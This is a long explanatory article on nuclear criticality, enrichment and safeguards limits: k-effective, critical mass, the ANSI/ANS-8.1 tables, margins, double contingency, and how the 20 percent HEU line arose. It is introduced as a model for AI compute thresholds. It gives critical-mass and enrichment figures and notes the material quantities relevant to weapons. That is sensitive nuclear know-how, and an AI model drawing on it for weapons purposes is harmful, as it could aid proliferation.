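# Nuclear quantity, enrichment and criticality limits, and their use as a model for AI thresholds

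## Chain reactions, enrichment and the three kinds of nuclear limit

Nuclear regulation depends on a small set of numbers. Some cap the amount of uranium or plutonium that a worker may put in one vessel. An enrichment level of 20 percent separates low-enriched uranium from the highly enriched kind that regulators treat as usable in weapons. Other numbers set how much material may go missing from a country's stocks before international inspectors should notice, and how heavily a site must guard what it holds. Most are bright lines, limits so exact that an inspector can recognise a breach without weighing the circumstances. The numbers are based partly on physical measurements and partly on decisions by committees and governments.

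Since 2023, governments have attached legal duties to AI models whose training compute exceeds a stated figure. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Supporters and critics of these thresholds often compare them with the limits on nuclear material.

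### Fission and the neutron balance

Isotopes are atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. Natural uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235, where 238 and 235 are the total numbers of protons and neutrons in each nucleus. The two isotopes are chemically almost identical but react differently when a neutron hits them. A uranium-235 nucleus that absorbs a neutron usually splits in two. This process, called fission, releases energy and typically two or three new neutrons. Uranium-238 can also split, but only if the neutron is fast enough. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body in Vienna that inspects civil nuclear programmes, uses "fissile" in its safeguards glossary only for isotopes that undergo fission with neutrons of any energy, including slow ones. The three most important fissile isotopes are uranium-235,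 plutonium-239 and uranium-233, and reactors produce the last two.

The new neutrons can split more nuclei, which release more neutrons, and so on in a chain reaction. Whether the reaction continues depends on how many neutrons cause another fission rather than escaping from the material or being absorbed by a nucleus that does not split. Suppose that 100 fissions release 250 neutrons, which is close to the average for uranium-235. If 100 of those neutrons cause new fissions, each generation is as large as the one before. If only 90 do, the generations shrink from 100 to 90 to 81 and so on, and the chain dies out after about a thousand fissions in total. If 101 do, the reaction grows by 1 percent per generation, with a great many generations every second.

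Physicists express this balance as k-effective, the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. Pruvost and Paxton (1996), in *Nuclear Criticality Safety Guide*, a handbook from the Los Alamos laboratory, put it as a ratio of rates, which comes to the same thing:

k-effective = neutrons produced by fission ÷ (neutrons absorbed + neutrons that leak out)

A system is critical when k-effective equals 1, subcritical below that and supercritical above it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses "critical" in *Criticality* to describe a power reactor in normal operation, so the word does not imply an emergency. In a storeroom or a chemical plant, the same condition is a criticality accident, an unintended chain reaction that releases a burst of radiation. The reaction grows until the energy it releases changes the system enough to bring k-effective back below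 1, for instance by filling a liquid with bubbles. Pruvost and Paxton regard damage to equipment as a minor concern, but the radiation can kill people nearby.

### Why critical mass is not one number

Critical mass is the amount of material at which k-effective reaches 1. It depends on the material's shape and density, what surrounds it and what is mixed into it. Popular accounts tend to give a single figure for uranium or plutonium, but that figure means little without these details.

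Shape matters because fissions occur throughout the volume of a lump, while neutrons leak out through its surface. For a sphere of radius r, the ratio of surface to volume is 3/r, so doubling the radius halves the ratio and a larger share of the neutrons stays inside. An infinitely large core would have no leakage, according to an IAEA training text on reactors. A sphere has the least surface for its volume, so any other shape needs more material to go critical. Plant designers use this fact when they choose vessels, because a solution that would be critical in a round tank can remain subcritical in a narrow enough cylinder of any length, or in a thin enough slab of any area. Pruvost and Paxton therefore give limits for these vessels as a diameter or a thickness, without a mass limit.

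Density has a similar effect. A neutron crossing loosely packed material meets fewer nuclei before it reaches the edge, so a heap of plutonium filings has a much larger critical mass than a solid ball of the same metal. Water, concrete or steel around a vessel lowers the critical mass by scattering some of the escaping neutrons back in. Safety handbooks usually assume at least 15 centimetres of water on every side. This assumption is usually cautious because few real vessels are surrounded by that much water, but it may not be cautious when concrete fits closely around the material, since such concrete can reflect neutrons better than water.

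Moderation, the slowing of neutrons, has a still larger effect. Fission releases fast neutrons, but slow ones are far more likely to split uranium-235. Water slows neutrons well because it contains so much hydrogen. A hydrogen nucleus weighs about as much as a neutron, so a neutron that strikes one gives up much of its energy, as a billiard ball does when it hits another. According to Pruvost and Paxton, the critical mass may be a few tens of kilograms when there is no hydrogen, as in dry metal. As the proportion of hydrogen rises, the critical mass falls to a minimum of a few hundred grams, roughly a hundredth of the starting figure, then climbs again as the mixture becomes more dilute. In a very dilute solution, the hydrogen absorbs so many neutrons that no quantity can go critical, as long as the water remains.

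These effects can combine in unintuitive ways. Subcritical containers exchange neutrons when they stand near one another, and flooding a tightly packed store of them can make the whole store critical. Draining a flooded store can do the same if the containers are larger and further apart, because the water between them had been absorbing neutrons. Cadmium is a strong neutron absorber, but a cadmium sheet around a vessel with no water outside it acts as a reflector. The IAEA, in *Criticality safety in the handling of fissile material* (2022), cautions that k-effective depends on so many variables that "anomalous" responses of this kind are common. An operator therefore cannot tell whether a room is safe from the mass of fissile material alone.

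### Enrichment

For uranium, the other main variable is enrichment, the percentage of the uranium that is uranium-235. The word also refers to the industrial process that raises this percentage. A kilogram of natural uranium contains about 7 grams of uranium-235, and a kilogram of ordinary reactor fuel, at 3.5 to 5 percent, contains 35 to 50 grams. Enriching uranium is hard because uranium-235 and uranium-238 have nearly the same chemical and physical properties. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) identifies this step as the main barrier to producing uranium for weapons. Plutonium is a different element, so ordinary chemistry can separate it from the uranium around it. Low-enriched uranium (LEU) is below 20 percent, and highly enriched uranium (HEU) is at 20 percent or above. The IAEA and the NRC both use this boundary. The upper part of the LEU range is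 called high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU). The standard definition runs from 5 percent, the top of the range for ordinary reactor fuel, to just under 20 percent, though some writers use the name only for uranium at 10 percent or more. Operators can also lower the enrichment of HEU by diluting it with natural uranium to make reactor fuel. Lower enrichment means fewer fissile atoms and more uranium-238, which captures neutrons mostly without splitting, so the critical mass rises as enrichment falls. Some mixtures have so few fissile atoms that they remain subcritical in any quantity, although Pruvost and Paxton add that a suitable reflector can make a few of them critical.

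### Three purposes

Regulators limit nuclear material for three separate reasons, and the same can of uranium may be subject to all of them at once.

Criticality safety aims to prevent accidents, which mostly endanger the plant's own workers. The danger comes from errors such as using a tank of the wrong shape, adding a batch twice, or letting water in where there should be none. Designers follow the double contingency rule, under which an accident is possible only if at least two unlikely, independent things go wrong. Safety is a national responsibility, and the IAEA's standards bind states only in operations the agency assists. Each country's regulator therefore sets the requirements, often with the help of industry standards, and plant operators work out the figures for each process.

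Safeguards are the accounting and inspection by which the IAEA checks that a state has not diverted nuclear material to weapons. Here the possible wrongdoer is the government that owns the material and keeps the accounts. Inspectors try to make early detection likely enough to deter diversion, but they do not physically prevent it, and the IAEA acknowledges that it cannot give absolute assurance. Its yardstick is the significant quantity, an approximate amount of material whose diversion inspectors should not miss, such as 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

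Each state is responsible for its own physical protection, meaning defence against theft and sabotage by people outside the government's control. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the IAEA helps when a state asks but has no legal authority over national protection. States share an international convention on physical protection and a set of IAEA recommendations, INFCIRC/225. *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document*, from Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, describes the two as the long-accepted international standard. Both contain a table that sorts material into categories by type and quantity, with stricter security for the higher categories.

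| Purpose | Quantity | Who sets it | Penalty for error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticality safety | Mass, dimensions or concentration in a vessel or store | National regulators and standards bodies; operators for each process | A burst of radiation that can kill workers |
| Safeguards | Significant quantity, in kilograms | IAEA | A state gets material for a weapon unnoticed |
| Physical protection | Category I, II or III, by type and mass | States, guided by a convention and IAEA recommendations | Thieves get material for a weapon |

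The consequences differ in speed as well as in kind. Operators who badly exceed a criticality limit may find out within seconds. If the significant quantity were too large, a diversion could go unnoticed for years, so a long record without a detected diversion would be weak evidence that the figure was right.

Measures for one purpose can also interfere with another. Guards would like to keep all the containers in one strongroom, where they are easy to watch, while criticality specialists would like to spread them out. Pruvost and Paxton mention this conflict and think that staff can readily resolve it once they recognise it. They also note that the purposes can help each other, because the surveys a plant carries out to account for its material sometimes reveal unexpected deposits of uranium or plutonium before they become a criticality hazard.

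### Relation, value and margin

A numerical limit has three parts: a physical relation, a value chosen on it, and a safety margin. Suppose a sign bars vehicles above 24 tonnes from a bridge. Engineers know from tests and calculations how the stress in the girders rises with the load on the deck. They choose a value on that relation, such as the 40 tonnes at which the weakest girder would begin to bend permanently. They could instead choose the load at which the bridge would collapse, or the load at which daily traffic would crack the steel within fifty years. They then subtract a margin, here 16 tonnes, because steel varies, rust thins it and drivers misjudge their cargo. Because of this margin, a 25-tonne lorry will almost certainly get across, but the limit is still sound.

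Someone who objects to the 24-tonne limit could be disputing any of its three parts. A load test can settle whether the girders are stronger than the engineers think. Whether permanent bending is the right thing to guard against depends on what people want from the bridge. The 16-tonne margin depends on how much the engineers don't know and how much worse a collapse would be than a detour.

The nuclear limits contain these parts in very different proportions. For the significant quantity, physics relates the amount of material to what someone could do with it, but the value depends on how the limit is defined. The IAEA defines it as the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded", and how remote a possibility must be before it can be excluded is a policy question. The figure also allows for material lost in processing, and the agency warns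 readers not to confuse it with a critical mass. The value of 25 kilograms doesn't conflict with the few hundred grams that suffice for a chain reaction in water, because the two figures measure different hazards. The relation is smooth at 20 percent enrichment, so the line there is a choice. Protection categories require even more judgement, since the risk of theft depends on thieves and guards as well as on uranium.

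Criticality limits are based mostly on a physical threshold. When there is enough mass for k-effective to reach 1, chain reactions that would have died out begin to sustain themselves. People choose only how far below this threshold to stay. The IAEA recommends starting from a subcritical value, using it to set a safety limit that includes a margin, and then setting an operating limit no higher than the safety limit, in terms that plant staff can measure and control. A US federal rule on spent-fuel storage, reproduced by FindLaw, requires designers to provide margins "commensurate with the uncertainties in the data and methods" used in their calculations.

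Two plants that keep the same margin in k-effective can have quite different room for error in kilograms, depending on the enrichment of their uranium solutions. Near the critical point, according to Pruvost and Paxton, a 1 percent change in k-effective corresponds to about 3 percent of the critical mass for most solutions of highly enriched uranium, about 6 percent for solutions at 10 percent enrichment, and more at lower enrichments.

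## How criticality limits are set: subcritical values, safety margins and double contingency

Engineers designed the first American plants for enriched uranium and plutonium before anyone had measured how much of either would go critical, because the measurements required material that the plants had yet to make. *Nuclear Criticality Safety* (Schlesser, 1997), a Los Alamos training course, reprints a history of this period by Hugh Paxton, co-author of the laboratory's handbook. According to Paxton, the fuel-processing plant at Hanford, in Washington State, was designed generously enough for operators to run it cautiously until they had the measurements.

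### From hand-built experiments to a written standard

The figures came from critical experiments, in which physicists bring fissile material up to the critical point, or just short of it, and record its mass, shape and surroundings. During the war they did this by hand because the work was urgent. On 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian was stacking reflector pieces around a core at Los Alamos when the assembly went past the critical point. He received about 800 rem and died 28 days later. The rem is a unit of radiation dose to the body, and several hundred at once can kill. On 21 May 1946 Louis Slotin was working with a plutonium ball when a piece of reflector slipped into place around it instead of coming down gradually. He received about 900 rem and died nine days later. Six other people received between 18 and 135 rem.

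Both times the metal heated up, expanded and stopped the reaction by itself before anyone could have moved. Each generation of neutrons takes longest in a watery solution. Even there, according to Schlesser's course, a system about 10 percent above critical multiplies its neutrons by a factor of about 22,000 in a tenth of a second and close to half a billion in two tenths. Nobody can intervene that quickly, so anything that protects the people in the room has to be in place beforehand.

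After Slotin's death, Los Alamos ran its experiments by remote control. Oak Ridge, and later Hanford, ran theirs in shielded cells. Data then accumulated quickly. By the 1990s, by the course's count, laboratories outside Russia had carried out about 50,000 critical and reactor experiments, with about 30 accidents and six deaths.

Slotin had been advising Dixon Callihan, among others, who came to Los Alamos in early 1946 with an Oak Ridge team to imitate the deposits of uranium that might build up inside an enrichment plant. Callihan later helped write the first general guide to the subject. *Nuclear Safety Guide* (Thomas, 1978), the second revision of that guide, reprints the original preface. Specialists from the American plants and laboratories met in October 1955 and appointed a committee, which included Callihan and Paxton. The government issued their guide as a classified report in 1956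 and released it the next year. Where the specialists disagreed about a figure, they mostly chose the stricter one, partly because they expected the guide to be most useful to organisations that handled little fissile material.

Because computers had improved, the 1978 revision used calculations, checked against experiments, to fill gaps in the data and sometimes to replace experiments altogether. It also removed the deliberate caution from the published values, which now included no general safety factor, and told the specialist at each plant to apply one suited to the operation. Readers who had treated the 1956 figures as safe to use directly could not do the same with the 1978 figures.

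Callihan also chaired the committee that wrote the first American standard, in 1964. Its successor is ANSI/ANS-8.1, which the American Nuclear Society, a professional body, publishes with the approval of the American National Standards Institute. The current text dates from 2014. Practitioners write the standard by consensus, and it has no legal force unless a regulator gives it that force. Canada's regulator, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), has copied much of it into its own rules, and its *REGDOC-2.4.3* reprints the standard's tables of limits. In the United States, the NRC's *Nuclear Criticality Safety Standards for Nuclear Materials Outside Reactor Cores* (2018) endorses the standard as one acceptable way for fuel plants to meet federal regulations, but plants may propose others.

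### Single-parameter limits

ANSI/ANS-8.1 contains tables of single-parameter limits. Each is a value of one quantity that keeps a system subcritical whatever the other quantities are. These are the main limits for solutions of uranium-235 and plutonium-239 in water, as the CNSC reprints them:

| Quantity | Uranium-235, as fluoride | Uranium-235, as nitrate | Plutonium-239, as nitrate |
|---|---|---|---|
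| Mass of fissile isotope | 0.76 kg | 0.78 kg | 0.48 kg |
| Diameter of cylinder | 13.7 cm | 14.4 cm | 15.4 cm |
| Thickness of slab | 4.4 cm | 4.9 cm | 5.5 cm |
| Volume of solution | 5.5 L | 6.2 L | 7.3 L |
| Concentration | 11.6 g/L | 11.6 g/L | 7.3 g/L |

An operator needs to meet the limit in only one row. Uranium fluoride solution in a pipe 13.7 centimetres across stays subcritical at any length and concentration. At 11.6 grams of uranium-235 per litre, it stays subcritical in a tank of any size. Plutonium has the lowest limits for mass and concentration but the highest for cylinder diameter and slab thickness, so neither element has the stricter limit in every row.

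The limits apply only to a uniform solution, with nothing settling out. The vessel must stand alone or be placed so that its neighbours have little effect, because its surroundings must not raise k-effective more than an unlimited thickness of water would. The limits also depend on chemical form. According to Schlesser's course, the minimum critical diameter for an idealised mixture of plutonium and water is about 13.0 centimetres, well below the 15.4 centimetres the table allows for plutonium nitrate, so a plant that switched to another compound and kept its pipes could be relying on a limit that no longer applied. For mixtures that may not be uniform, the CNSC gives lower mass limits of 700 grams of uranium-235 and 450 grams of plutonium-239, which hold for any compound. Real plutonium is always a mixture of isotopes, so the NRC wants plants that use the concentration limit to check that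 their particular mixture is on the safe side.

These values are also close to the point of criticality. For highly enriched uranium in water, Schlesser's course gives a minimum critical mass of about 800 grams and a minimum critical diameter of 14.2 centimetres, so the limits in the uranium fluoride column are only about 5 and 4 percent lower. That gap allows for errors in the data and calculations, but not for operating mistakes such as a worker misreading a scale. The CNSC therefore requires a further margin below the tabulated value, and tells plants to include margins in their process specifications for process variation and for accidentally exceeding a limit.

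Enrichment also has single-parameter limits. Uranium metal mixed evenly with water stays subcritical in any quantity if no more than 0.93 percent of the uranium is uranium-235. The limit is 0.96 percent for the oxides and 1.96 percent for the nitrate. Natural uranium, at 0.7 percent, is below all of these. The CNSC exempts any amount of it from criticality rules as long as the site has no other fissionable material and no significant amount of graphite, heavy water or any other moderator better than ordinary water.

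A single-parameter limit has to assume the worst about every other parameter, and the standard calls such limits "inconveniently and uneconomically small" for many purposes. A plant that controls two quantities together, such as mass and concentration, can work with a larger value of each. The standard has no tailored limits for uranium enriched to between 5 and 20 percent (HALEU). The working group gave notice of a revision in December 2017, and the American Nuclear Society's status page *ANS-8 Nuclear Criticality Safety Standards*, updated in November 2026, lists the group as still drafting HALEU limits. Until it finishes, a HALEU plant can use the limits for pure uranium-235, which are safe but stricter than it needs, or calculate its own.

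### Why designers prefer shape to rules

A plant can keep a fissile solution subcritical by holding it in a vessel too narrow for it to go critical, which is called favourable or safe geometry. It can also use a larger tank and instruct staff never to put more than a set mass of fissile material in it, which is called administrative control. The CNSC tells licensees to rely on equipment dimensions where practicable.

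Limits on shape give people fewer chances to make a mistake than limits on mass. An inspector can measure a pipe before the plant opens, and it will still be the same width ten years later unless it corrodes or bulges. A mass limit depends on people weighing, sampling, calculating and recording correctly for every batch. In a 1972 report quoted in Schlesser's course, Paxton remarked that specialists rarely consider an error in the record of a chemical analysis a remote possibility, because people so often misplace a decimal point or miscopy a number. On 30 December 1958, a worker at Los Alamos received a fatal dose of radiation from a large tank, in an area that had run under administrative controls for more than seven years without trouble. The laboratory was already planning to replace its large tanks with vessels of safer shapes.

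Los Alamos dissolved plutonium compounds in near-spherical five-litre pots, which would stay just subcritical even under water. For larger volumes it used pipes 15 centimetres across, which hold about 18 litres per metre. One group built a 70-litre tank only 8 centimetres thick, with bolts through it to stop pressure from pushing the walls apart. The flat tank is thicker than the single-parameter limits allow, and the pipes are wider than they allow for uranium, though not for plutonium nitrate. Both are acceptable because nothing near them reflects many neutrons. Without a reflector, a pipe of uranium or plutonium solution would have to be about 21 centimetres across to go critical, and a slab about 12 centimetres thick. The group therefore mounted its flat tank high up and away from other equipment, and ran a calculation specific to that tank.

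Even safe geometry depends on some rules. Narrow tanks can go critical together if staff put enough of them close to one another. A solution that is harmless in a long column may go critical when someone drains it into a round drum, and a concentrated solution in a five-litre pot may do so when someone dilutes it in a bigger vessel. Safe geometry reduces the number of instructions that lives depend on, and staff seldom have occasion to break most of those that remain. The CNSC prefers neutron absorbers that are a solid, permanent part of the equipment for a similar reason, since somebody has to keep proving that absorbers dissolved in the liquid are still there.

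### The margin on k-effective

Most real equipment does not match a simple cylinder or slab, so designers calculate its k-effective with a computer code that simulates the random paths of many neutrons. They validate the code to learn how far to trust its results, and use the validation to set an upper subcritical limit, the highest calculated k-effective they will accept.

Validation starts with benchmark experiments, in which a laboratory brought a system to critical and documented it well enough for someone else to model. The true k-effective of each system is 1, or very near it. The analyst runs the code on the benchmarks and compares the calculated values with the true ones. The experiments Callihan's team carried out in 1946 are now used as benchmarks. According to Schlesser's course, the KENO code calculates a k-effective of 0.999 for one of their assemblies that was critical.

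One experiment is weak evidence of the code's accuracy, so the analyst uses a set of experiments that resemble the planned process in materials, enrichment, moderation and reflection. Suppose the code's results for the set average 0.995 instead of 1. The code's bias is then 0.005 on the low side. A low bias is dangerous because the code would report some exactly critical systems as slightly subcritical.

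The answers also scatter around their average, partly because of the code and its nuclear data, and partly because the dimensions and compositions in the experiments are not known perfectly. The analyst adds an allowance for any difference between the benchmarks and the plant. Suppose the total uncertainty is 0.010.

Finally comes the administrative margin, an extra amount that does not depend on the comparison with experiments. With a margin of 0.05, the sum is:

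upper subcritical limit = 1 − 0.005 (bias) − 0.010 (uncertainty) − 0.05 (margin) = 0.935

The designer now models the tank under the worst credible conditions, such as being overfilled and flooded. If the code gives a k-effective of 0.928 and its statistical error could add 0.004, the total is 0.932 and the tank passes. At 0.940 it would fail, although the best estimate of its true k-effective would be about 0.945, which is comfortably subcritical. The designer would then have to make the tank narrower, put less in it, or find benchmarks that reduce the uncertainty.

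If the code had averaged 1.004 on the benchmarks, it would be overestimating by 0.004, and an analyst might want to raise the limit by that amount. The NRC has historically refused to allow this, so a code's bias can lower the limit but almost never raise it. The NRC may consider individual exceptions where the licensee can show what causes the bias.

The method is limited by the experiments available. Under the CNSC's rules, an analyst cannot establish a bias without experimental data. Agreement between two codes is not a substitute, since both may share the same faulty data. An analyst may extend a trend in the bias somewhat beyond the range of the experiments, but must then allow for more uncertainty. The American Nuclear Society's working group on mixed plutonium-uranium fuels has finished its calculations for six sets of limits, and reports that benchmark experiments are still scarce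 for some neutron energies.

### What justifies 0.05?

Unlike the bias and the uncertainty, the administrative margin does not come from measurements. It allows for errors that the benchmarks may not reveal, such as a flaw in the nuclear data that cancels out in the experiments but not in the plant, or a mistake in the designer's model of the tank. The CNSC's validation rules require a margin large enough to ensure that a system calculated to be subcritical really is, and they allow it to vary with the composition of the material. Separately, the CNSC sets a minimum margin of 5 percent in k-effective.

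A rough check suggests that this floor is a sensible size. By the rule of thumb in the Los Alamos handbook, 1 percent in k-effective corresponds to about 3 percent of the critical mass for solutions of highly enriched uranium, so 5 percent corresponds to about 15 percent. For a critical mass of 800 grams, that gives a limit of 680 grams. If a plant does not calculate k-effective, the CNSC requires it either to use a flat limit of 700 grams of uranium-235 or to keep a margin of 20 percent of the critical mass, which would give a limit of 640 grams. The three limits are close, but the physics gives no reason to choose 0.05 over 0.04 or 0.06.

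The NRC's rules for fuel storage at power reactors show more clearly how a margin can depend on judgement. Section 50.68 of the federal energy regulations, *Criticality accident requirements*, applies to plants that choose it in place of a criticality monitoring requirement. Used fuel sits in racks in a pool, often with boron, a neutron absorber, dissolved in the water. If the plant's calculation ignores the boron, k-effective must not exceed 0.95 with the racks full of the most reactive fuel. If the calculation counts the boron, k-effective must not exceed 0.95 with the boron present and must stay below 1.0 if plain water replaces it. For racks of new fuel, the limit is 0.95 when they are flooded with water and 0.98 when they are filled with a thinner substance containing hydrogen, such as foam or mist, at the density that gives the highest k-effective.

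These figures all apply at "a 95 percent probability, 95 percent confidence level", so they already account for bias and uncertainty. In the example above, a rack would meet the 0.95 limit only if the code calculated a value of 0.935 or less. The remaining margin is 0.05 for ordinary water, 0.02 for foam or mist, and almost nothing for a pool that has lost all its boron. The physics of a chain reaction is the same in each case, so the NRC presumably accepts a thinner margin where the condition is less likely to occur.

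Some specialists object to any fixed ceiling on k-effective. Thomas McLaughlin, the main instructor on the Los Alamos course, argued in a 1995 talk that experienced practitioners avoid using k-effective alone as a measure of safety. Many universities keep teaching assemblies of natural uranium rods in tanks of water, whose k-effective can exceed 0.98. Experiments have shown that these rods cannot go critical in ordinary water in any arrangement, so the assemblies need no criticality controls. A limit of 0.95 would ban them without improving safety. McLaughlin also thought that if ten containers were the fewest that could go critical in some unlikely mishap, a limit of nine might be entirely acceptable, provided staff could be sure no tenth would arrive.

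A low k-effective can also be misleading, because it measures only how far a system is from critical in its present state. A designer needs to know how easily an ordinary mistake could make the system critical. For example, a long thin column of solution may be far below critical but could become critical if someone drains it into a drum.

McLaughlin's case is strongest where experiments cover the exact system being assessed, as they do for the university rods. No such experiments exist for a new arrangement that has only been modelled on a computer, and a standard margin protects against misplaced confidence in the model. An inspector can also check a fixed ceiling without being an expert in the process. American regulators have since moved some way towards McLaughlin's position on cases that physics can settle. In June 2026 the NRC proposed a broad loosening of its rules for fuel plants.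 Nuclear News' *NRC to make sweeping changes to fuel cycle regs* (2026) traces the proposal to executive orders and a 2024 law. According to Power Magazine, one proposed change would let a plant apply for relief from criticality alarm requirements if it can demonstrate from the laws of physics that criticality is not credible.

### Double contingency

All these margins depend on the designer having thought of the right mishaps. Under the double contingency principle in ANSI/ANS-8.1, a process should be designed so that a criticality accident requires at least two unlikely, independent and concurrent changes in conditions.

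A plant that handles highly enriched uranium might have a round tank that is too wide for its shape alone to prevent criticality, so the plant limits the tank to one batch, 350 grams of uranium-235. If an operator loses track and adds a second batch, the tank holds 700 grams, which is still subcritical in any mixture with water. A third batch would bring it to 1,050 grams, enough to go critical with the right amount of water. Criticality therefore seems to require two separate errors.

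The first word to test is "unlikely". Suppose the laboratory reports a solution as 12 grams per litre when it is really 120. The operator measures out 29 litres, believing this is one batch, and puts 3.5 kilograms into the tank. The cause is a single misplaced decimal point, the very error that Paxton refused to call remote. The tank therefore fails the test, and the plant needs another barrier, such as a radiation detector on the feed pipe that closes a valve when the solution is too concentrated.

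That barrier helps only if it is independent. A technician who calibrates the detector with a sample from the same laboratory may introduce that laboratory's error into it. Two supervisors who sign the same incorrect report count as only one check. The two extra batches might not be independent either, because one missing page in the logbook could lead an operator to add both. Engineers call it common-cause failure when a single event defeats several safeguards.

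A shared cause of failure can make it much more likely that two safeguards fail together. Suppose each safeguard fails once in 1,000 batches. If the failures are fully independent, both safeguards fail together once in a million batches. If one in ten of the first safeguard's failures has a cause that also disables the second, both fail together about once in 10,000 batches, a hundred times as often, even though each safeguard on its own is as reliable as before. A plant that runs 1,000 batches a year would then expect a double failure about once every ten years instead of once every thousand.

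The word "concurrent" matters because an unnoticed failure can persist until a second one occurs. If the detector on the feed pipe fails in March and no one tests it, there is no second barrier when an analysis is wrong in October. The CNSC therefore requires that staff be able to test each engineered control, and it advises plants not to count duplicate equipment as a backup if they cannot test the items separately. It also recommends diversity, meaning safeguards that work in different ways, so that one fault is less likely to disable them all. The NRC instructs its inspectors to watch for "pseudo-controls", which appear in the safety analysis but would do little to stop an accident.

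Applying the double contingency principle still takes judgment. Paxton called it a "rather subjective rule" that does little more than establish a point of view. In Paxton's example, a leak between a tank and the water jacket around it might be likely, unlikely or practically impossible, depending on the material, the construction and the temperature, and only someone who knows the equipment can judge which.

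### Requirement or guidance?

Specialists have disagreed for decades about how binding the double contingency principle is. In standards of this kind, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The 1964 committee wrote that designs "should, in general" provide for two unlikely changes, and later committees kept the "should". A later edition added a "shall" that requires plants to determine, before an operation begins, that the whole process will be subcritical under normal and credible abnormal conditions.

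In the 1995 paper *Double Contingency: Why All The Fuss and Confusion?*, which Schlesser's course reprints, McLaughlin treats the "shall" as the real obligation and double contingency as a guide to meeting it. People who treat the guide as the goal may stop thinking once they have counted two contingencies, and could miss a third problem in the process. Paxton had a related worry that detailed rules from distant authorities encourage staff to feel that "Someone else is taking care of us".

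The distinction has legal consequences. The NRC's 2018 guide states that a company that commits to a standard is bound by its requirements but not necessarily by its recommendations. A plant could thus adopt ANSI/ANS-8.1 in full without committing to double contingency. In 2000, the NRC closed much of this gap by making adherence to the principle a design criterion for new fuel plants. Canada's CNSC keeps the "should" for double contingency, but on the same page it uses "shall" for a closely related requirement, that no single failure may stop the engineered controls from working.

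The two formulations usually lead to the same design. They differ when a single mishap could cause an accident but the plant's staff judge it too improbable to be credible. The process then satisfies the "shall", since it stays subcritical in every case the staff consider credible, but it does not satisfy double contingency as Paxton explained it, in which no single mishap may cause an accident "regardless of its probability of occurrence". A second barrier protects workers when the experts have misjudged what is credible, and this seems a better reason for making the principle binding than any argument about the wording. McLaughlin's point about counting still holds, because an inspector can verify that a document lists two contingencies far more easily than they can verify that either is unlikely.

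The American standard does not define "credible" and relies on the judgment of the professionals involved. The CNSC counts any abnormal condition that would occur at least once in a million years. The two fully independent safeguards in the example fail together once in a thousand years, so a Canadian plant would have to show that the tank stays subcritical even then, or add another safeguard. A process can therefore satisfy double contingency without meeting the Canadian cut-off, and vice versa.

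### One contingency behind shielding

Shielding can also protect people from a criticality accident. Paxton pointed out in 1972 that a plant can enclose a process in shielding and then tolerate a higher chance of an accident, and that in at least two cases this had cost less than an unshielded process with stricter controls. ANSI/ANS-8.10, a companion standard for shielded operations, allows the number of unlikely changes needed for an accident to fall from two to one, provided that an accident would give no more than 10 rem to anyone outside the shielded area and no more than 0.5 rem to anyone outside the restricted part of the site. The NRC accepts higher doses for the same purpose, 25 rem for a worker and 5 rem for a person outside the area that the plant controls.

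The American Nuclear Society's *ANS Issues a Response to an Inquiry on ANS-8.10-2015* (May 2026) answers a user who asked how ANS-8.10 can allow a single unlikely change to cause an accident when the main standard, ANSI/ANS-8.1, requires a process to stay subcritical under every credible abnormal condition. The society confirmed that this is allowed but advised plants to keep such operations to a minimum. It added that where prevention rests mainly on procedures, no single inadvertent departure from them should be able to cause an accident.

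The society denied any contradiction, saying that managers may apply a less stringent definition of "credible abnormal condition" when shielding protects the staff. The policy is reasonable, because the main losses in past accidents behind shielding were interrupted work and money. The explanation is more awkward, because it makes the meaning of "credible" depend on who would be hurt, while shielding does not make a fault such as a leaking valve any less probable. It would be clearer to admit that the "shall" in ANSI/ANS-8.1 is weaker for shielded operations than it looks. The society comes close to doing so when it writes that ANSI/ANS-8.10 is more about protecting personnel than about preventing an accident.

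The user also asked what happens when people have to go inside. The society replied that the allowance lapses and ANSI/ANS-8.1 applies in full while they are there. A tank that normally needs only one contingency may therefore need two when a maintenance crew comes in to repair a pump, even if the tank's contents and k-effective have not changed.

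## How 20 percent became the line for highly enriched uranium, 1954 to 1980

The line at 20 percent enrichment began with a decision about which reactor fuel the United States could safely send abroad, whereas the committees that wrote the criticality standards worked down from a measured critical point. On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers contribute uranium from their stockpiles to peaceful uses, a plan that became Atoms for Peace. Brown and Glaser (2016), in *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium*, trace the line to this plan and give several motives for the plan. The administration hoped to ease public fear of atomic energy. Eisenhower believed that giving away enriched uranium would not hamper American weapons work, while similar gifts might hold back the Soviet Union, which had less to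 spare. Another motive was commercial, since a country that bought a small American research reactor might later buy an American power station.

In May 1954 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, warned the American secretary of state that spreading power reactors around the world would increase the material available for weapons. In August the National Security Council, which advises the president on foreign and defence policy, recommended that the United States help other countries build research reactors and supply the fuel, provided the fuel was "of less than weapons grade".

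### The 1954 memorandum

Lawrence Hafstad, director of reactor development at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), had to define that phrase. The AEC then ran both the weapons programme and civil nuclear research. Hafstad's AEC memorandum, *Research Reactors for Foreign Application* (1954), notes that there had been "no official determination" of which enrichments counted as weapons quality, and discusses three possible places for a line.

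The lowest was about 5 percent, the estimated enrichment below which no amount of uranium could support a nuclear explosion. The second was 10 percent. Los Alamos had advised that uranium at this level was unsuitable for any practical weapon, but it could not say exactly at what enrichment uranium became suitable. Hafstad considered 10 percent uranium safe in any quantity.

The third was 20 percent. The memorandum considered uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent "not of weapons significance" only if the total held by any one country stayed below a cap, which fell as the enrichment rose. At 20 percent the cap was about 31 kilograms of uranium, containing about 6 kilograms of uranium-235. Hafstad conceded that in theory this much might be enough for a single weapon, though making one would take "the utmost ingenuity". The cap's safety margin therefore came from the difficulty of making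 a weapon with that much material rather than from the quantity itself.

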